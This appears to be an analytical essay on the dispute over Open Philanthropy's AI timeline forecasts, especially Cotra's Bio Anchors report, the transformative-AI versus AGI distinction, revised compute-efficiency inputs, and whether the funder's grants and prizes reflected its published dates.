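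He didn't accept "10% by 2036" as an excuse. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week, just as others are starting to listen to calls for the lifeboats. He thought the small probability did harm because it let people feel they had taken the danger seriously.

Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Internal debate didn't count, and neither did anything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He thought ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable, and his theory was that the staff had settled on beliefs that would not embarrass them in front of people they cared about. The cut-off is fair, because holding a belief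 once it is respectable is poor evidence that someone would have held it earlier.

### Transformative AI or AGI?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and a former researcher at Epoch AI, objected that Cotra had not forecast AGI. He quoted her threshold of 20–30% growth a year and said that nothing had refuted her median date for reaching it. His own median date was around 2045.

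He is right about the wording of the report, but her calculation estimated when software with roughly the abilities of a human brain would arrive. Growth entered only through her judgement that such software would be enough to produce it. Suppose that the software arrives in 2032, companies use it wherever it is profitable, and the world economy grows by only 5% a year until 2050. The published median for 20–30% growth would look reasonable, but only because two errors had cancelled out. She would have predicted the capability about twenty years too late and been wrong that it was sufficient.

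Most people in the dispute used "transformative AI" and "AGI" interchangeably, including those defending Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky repeated his 2021 forecasts for transformative AI in his reply, then said that "a 10-50% chance of AGI by 2036" had felt like plenty to justify urgent action. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy has funded, also cited the 2016 post as a forecast of AGI. Scott Alexander had been more careful in 2022, when he wrote in *Biological Anchors* that a transition like the industrial revolution would probably require AI about as smart as humans. By February 2026, he was calling Cotra's result an "AGI timeline" in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten.

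Coefficient Giving still introduces the subject in terms of AI's capabilities, even though its fund is named after the impact-based term. The fund's page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, starts from the possibility that AI will soon outperform people in nearly all cognitive domains.

Yudkowsky read the forecast much as the funder's own people did. One commenter distinguished transformative AI from an AI able to kill everyone and then run the economy without major disruption, and guessed that Cotra's median of 2050 for the first implied about 2056 for the second. If that guess is right, treating the two as one event moved the date by about six years, which is small compared with a disagreement of two decades.

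### What made the date late

People who reran the calculation with different inputs provide better evidence about why the date was so late. Astral Codex Ten describes an assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with data that Epoch AI collected between 2020 and 2025. Cotra and Davidson had predicted fairly accurately how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. But they expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and it actually became about 3 times as efficient. Altogether, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

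By a rough calculation, the choice of growth rate changes the forecast by about ten years. The guess based on medium-length tasks was 3 × 10³⁴ operations, or 3 × 10¹¹ times what GPT-3 took. If computing grows by a factor of *r* each year, closing that gap takes log(3 × 10¹¹) / log *r* years. That is about 21 years with *r* = 3.6, which gives 2041, and about 11 years with *r* = 10.7, which gives 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she also gave weight to more demanding guesses and expected the growth in computing to run into economic limits.

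Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time, between two and three and a half years, because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not at a transformative model. Later research instead suggested a faster rate than in the image study, because progress is slower on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements, and matching a 2012 image program was an easy task by 2019.

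When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The milestone stayed the same, so the whole change came from the inputs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who argued against using economic growth as a milestone, had reached a similar date years earlier. He thought Cotra's framework was the best available and, in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, compared it to a climate model. In the 2025 discussion, he recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Karnofsky now thinks Kokotajlo was more correct than he was in an exchange they had at the time.

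Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from this. If the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, he asked, why not admit that people start with an intuition and choose inputs to match? Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. The exchange makes the definition look even less important, because both men were arguing about what had determined the inputs, and neither suggested that a different milestone would have fixed them.

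In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for what counted as transformative. She didn't say how many of the ten years the lower bar accounted for.

Yudkowsky's account of the method hasn't entirely held up either. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more computation and steadily better methods, as Cotra expected, rather than from the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky predicted. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought either way, because if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find another one first. Alexander thinks that argument was basically right.

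### One set of beliefs, two dates

The choice of milestone can still move a forecast by many years. Suppose a forecaster is confident that in 2032 AI will be able to cheaply do all the research work that humans do. That ability is PASTA, so her date for PASTA is 2032.

She also thinks research will not transform production straight away. In her forecast, the AI of 2032 can design excellent robots, but people have to build the factories that make them, and the factories need power stations. She expects the world economy to grow 5% a year for the first eight years, even if everyone uses the software wherever it is profitable. In 2040 she expects the robots to go into mass production, and software that can run them to raise growth to 25% a year.

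The software of 2032 fails Cotra's test of doubling the world economy within four years, because growth of 5% a year multiplies the economy by only about 1.22 in that time. The software of 2040 passes, because growth of 25% a year multiplies it by about 2.44. Her date for transformative AI in the growth sense is therefore 2040, although her views have not changed.

A colleague might agree with her about 2032 but expect AI to solve the problem of robots and factories within a year, so his dates would be 2032 and 2033. If they compared only their growth dates, they would seem to disagree about AI by seven years, when they actually disagree about how long it would take to build the robots and factories.

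Karnofsky now gives transformative AI a better than even chance by about 2031, while Barnett's date is 2045. Part of that gap may reflect disagreement about growth rather than about what machines will be able to do. That disagreement can't explain much of Cotra's 2052 date, though, because her calculation included no extra years for robots or factories.

### What people around the funder believed

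Yudkowsky was partly right about what Open Philanthropy believed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that if one had to attribute a view to the organisation around 2020, it would be a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, a later forecast than Cotra's. He accepted that these might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the later change was, but he knew of very few people whose comparably specific statements now look more correct.

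The charge against Oxford is weaker. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, asked well-known colleagues there to draw curves showing when they expected AGI. He reported eight medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, only 17 years away at the time. The participants didn't see one another's curves during the exercise, so they are less likely to have copied a fashionable date.

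Eight people at one institute are a small sample, and they did not control Open Philanthropy's money. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, addressed the funder's views more directly. Yudkowsky had him in mind as an example of the Oxford view, and MacAskill admitted that his own timelines had been wrong. But he remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expecting AGI in 10 to 20 years, and people around the organisation generally expecting it sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

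One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept confidential. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important enough to join in building and overlook the risk. If this account is accurate, it weakens the charge that nobody at Open Philanthropy held such views but strengthens the charge about promotion, since the public would have heard mainly the later dates.

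Davidson's report on takeoff speeds is a better test of promotion. It put the median for AGI at 2043, and Open Philanthropy published it in January 2023, two months too late to meet Yudkowsky's condition. But someone who worked on the engineering said that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and an almost final report well before ChatGPT. Shah added that a large, timid organisation could hardly have noticed the change in mood, reversed its policy and polished a long report in two months. This is fairly convincing evidence that staff were free to reach earlier dates than Cotra's, but it doesn't show that anyone at Open Philanthropy publicly backed the much shorter timelines that Yudkowsky considered sane.

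In August 2022, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

### Where the money was aimed

A funder's median timeline is a poor guide to its grants. Shlegeris thought most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had targeted futures with shorter timelines and higher risk than the two reports suggested, because many staff considered those futures easier to influence.

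Suppose the staff think there is a 15% chance that transformative AI will come within 15 years. They also think a grant made now would do ten times as much good in that case, because the field is small and later funders won't have time to catch up. The early case contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected value and the late case 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so almost two thirds of the grant's expected value comes from the outcome the staff consider unlikely. This is true whether their median estimate for when transformative AI will arrive is 2050 or 2080.

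Karnofsky said that while he oversaw the work on AI risk, from 2016 to 2022, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader who focuses on whether to buy or sell a stock and how to limit losses, and puts much less effort into predicting its exact price. He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy.

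These recollections come from people whose judgement Yudkowsky was attacking, and one of them runs an organisation that was partly funded by the grants. But the order of events supports their account. The staff were acting on the 10% forecast four years before Cotra's draft existed, so her median cannot have determined the earlier grants. It could have influenced grants made between late 2020 and ChatGPT's release, when Yudkowsky could also have heard staff describe Cotra and Carlsmith as representative.

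He replied that he expected the papers to do more harm than good when a funder tells applicants that AI is probably many years off and probably won't kill everyone, but that it would like some papers just in case. He thought researchers would know what the funder wanted to hear, and those who said it would get the money. Shah remembered Open Philanthropy's staff trying to prevent this. When he asked one of them for an opinion, the person declined to give it for fear that grantees would change their views to match. Shah found this frustrating, but he granted that researchers might have conformed anyway.

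Shlegeris pointed out that his evidence, even if correct, did not seem to affect what Yudkowsky cared about. By then, Shlegeris was defending the choice of which futures to prepare for, while Yudkowsky was criticizing the effect the funder's tone had had on everyone else.

### What the grant records can show

Open Philanthropy's most debated grant was the $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and Open Philanthropy said when it announced the grant that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, not from the money. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the host asked Karnofsky whether he regretted the grant.

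The board seat shows that Open Philanthropy wanted influence over OpenAI in particular. That makes more sense if OpenAI might build something important fairly soon, because a board seat loses its value when the director leaves or another company takes the lead. But a funder with a median estimate of 2060 could have bought the same seat as a cheap precaution. A commenter similarly argued that the grant could be explained by long timelines, short timelines, or reasons unrelated to timelines. The case for a board seat is also the same whether one calls what OpenAI might build AGI or transformative AI.

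*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes a different obstacle. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding intermediate goals that would clearly make good outcomes from transformative AI more likely. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. A better forecast or definition of transformative AI would not have resolved that uncertainty.

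Concern about its reputation may also have influenced Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy's write-up said that it could have given anything between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. Another rumour in the discussion was that academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy's staff feared for their own credibility. These accounts support Yudkowsky's picture of an organisation that worried about how it looked, but they are not evidence that its timelines determined the amount.

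Yudkowsky also complained that all the prize money in the 2023 Worldviews Contest went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, although events were moving the other way. He took this as a sign that the staff welcomed only criticism that pushed them further towards respectable opinion. A prize doesn't show that the judges agreed with an essay, and another commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy was not very excited by the entries. But outsiders could still have drawn conclusions from the pattern he described, even if the judges disagreed with the winning essays.

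Yudkowsky suspected that professional forecasters had also guessed which answers Open Philanthropy wanted. The figures don't fit that suspicion well. In 2020, Open Philanthropy's Bio Anchors report predicted that someone would spend $1 billion on training a single model by 2025. In 2022, forecasters with strong records expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Anyone trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given much higher numbers. Yudkowsky conceded that the forecasters may have been worse than Open Philanthropy at forecasting AI.

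All of this evidence concerns grants or prizes that Open Philanthropy awarded, whereas Yudkowsky's complaint is largely about work that it never supported. Shah didn't recall many projects in 2020 that were ready to take money to warn the public about short timelines. A list of the proposals that the staff turned down between 2020 and 2022, with their reasons, would test the complaint much better than the grants do.
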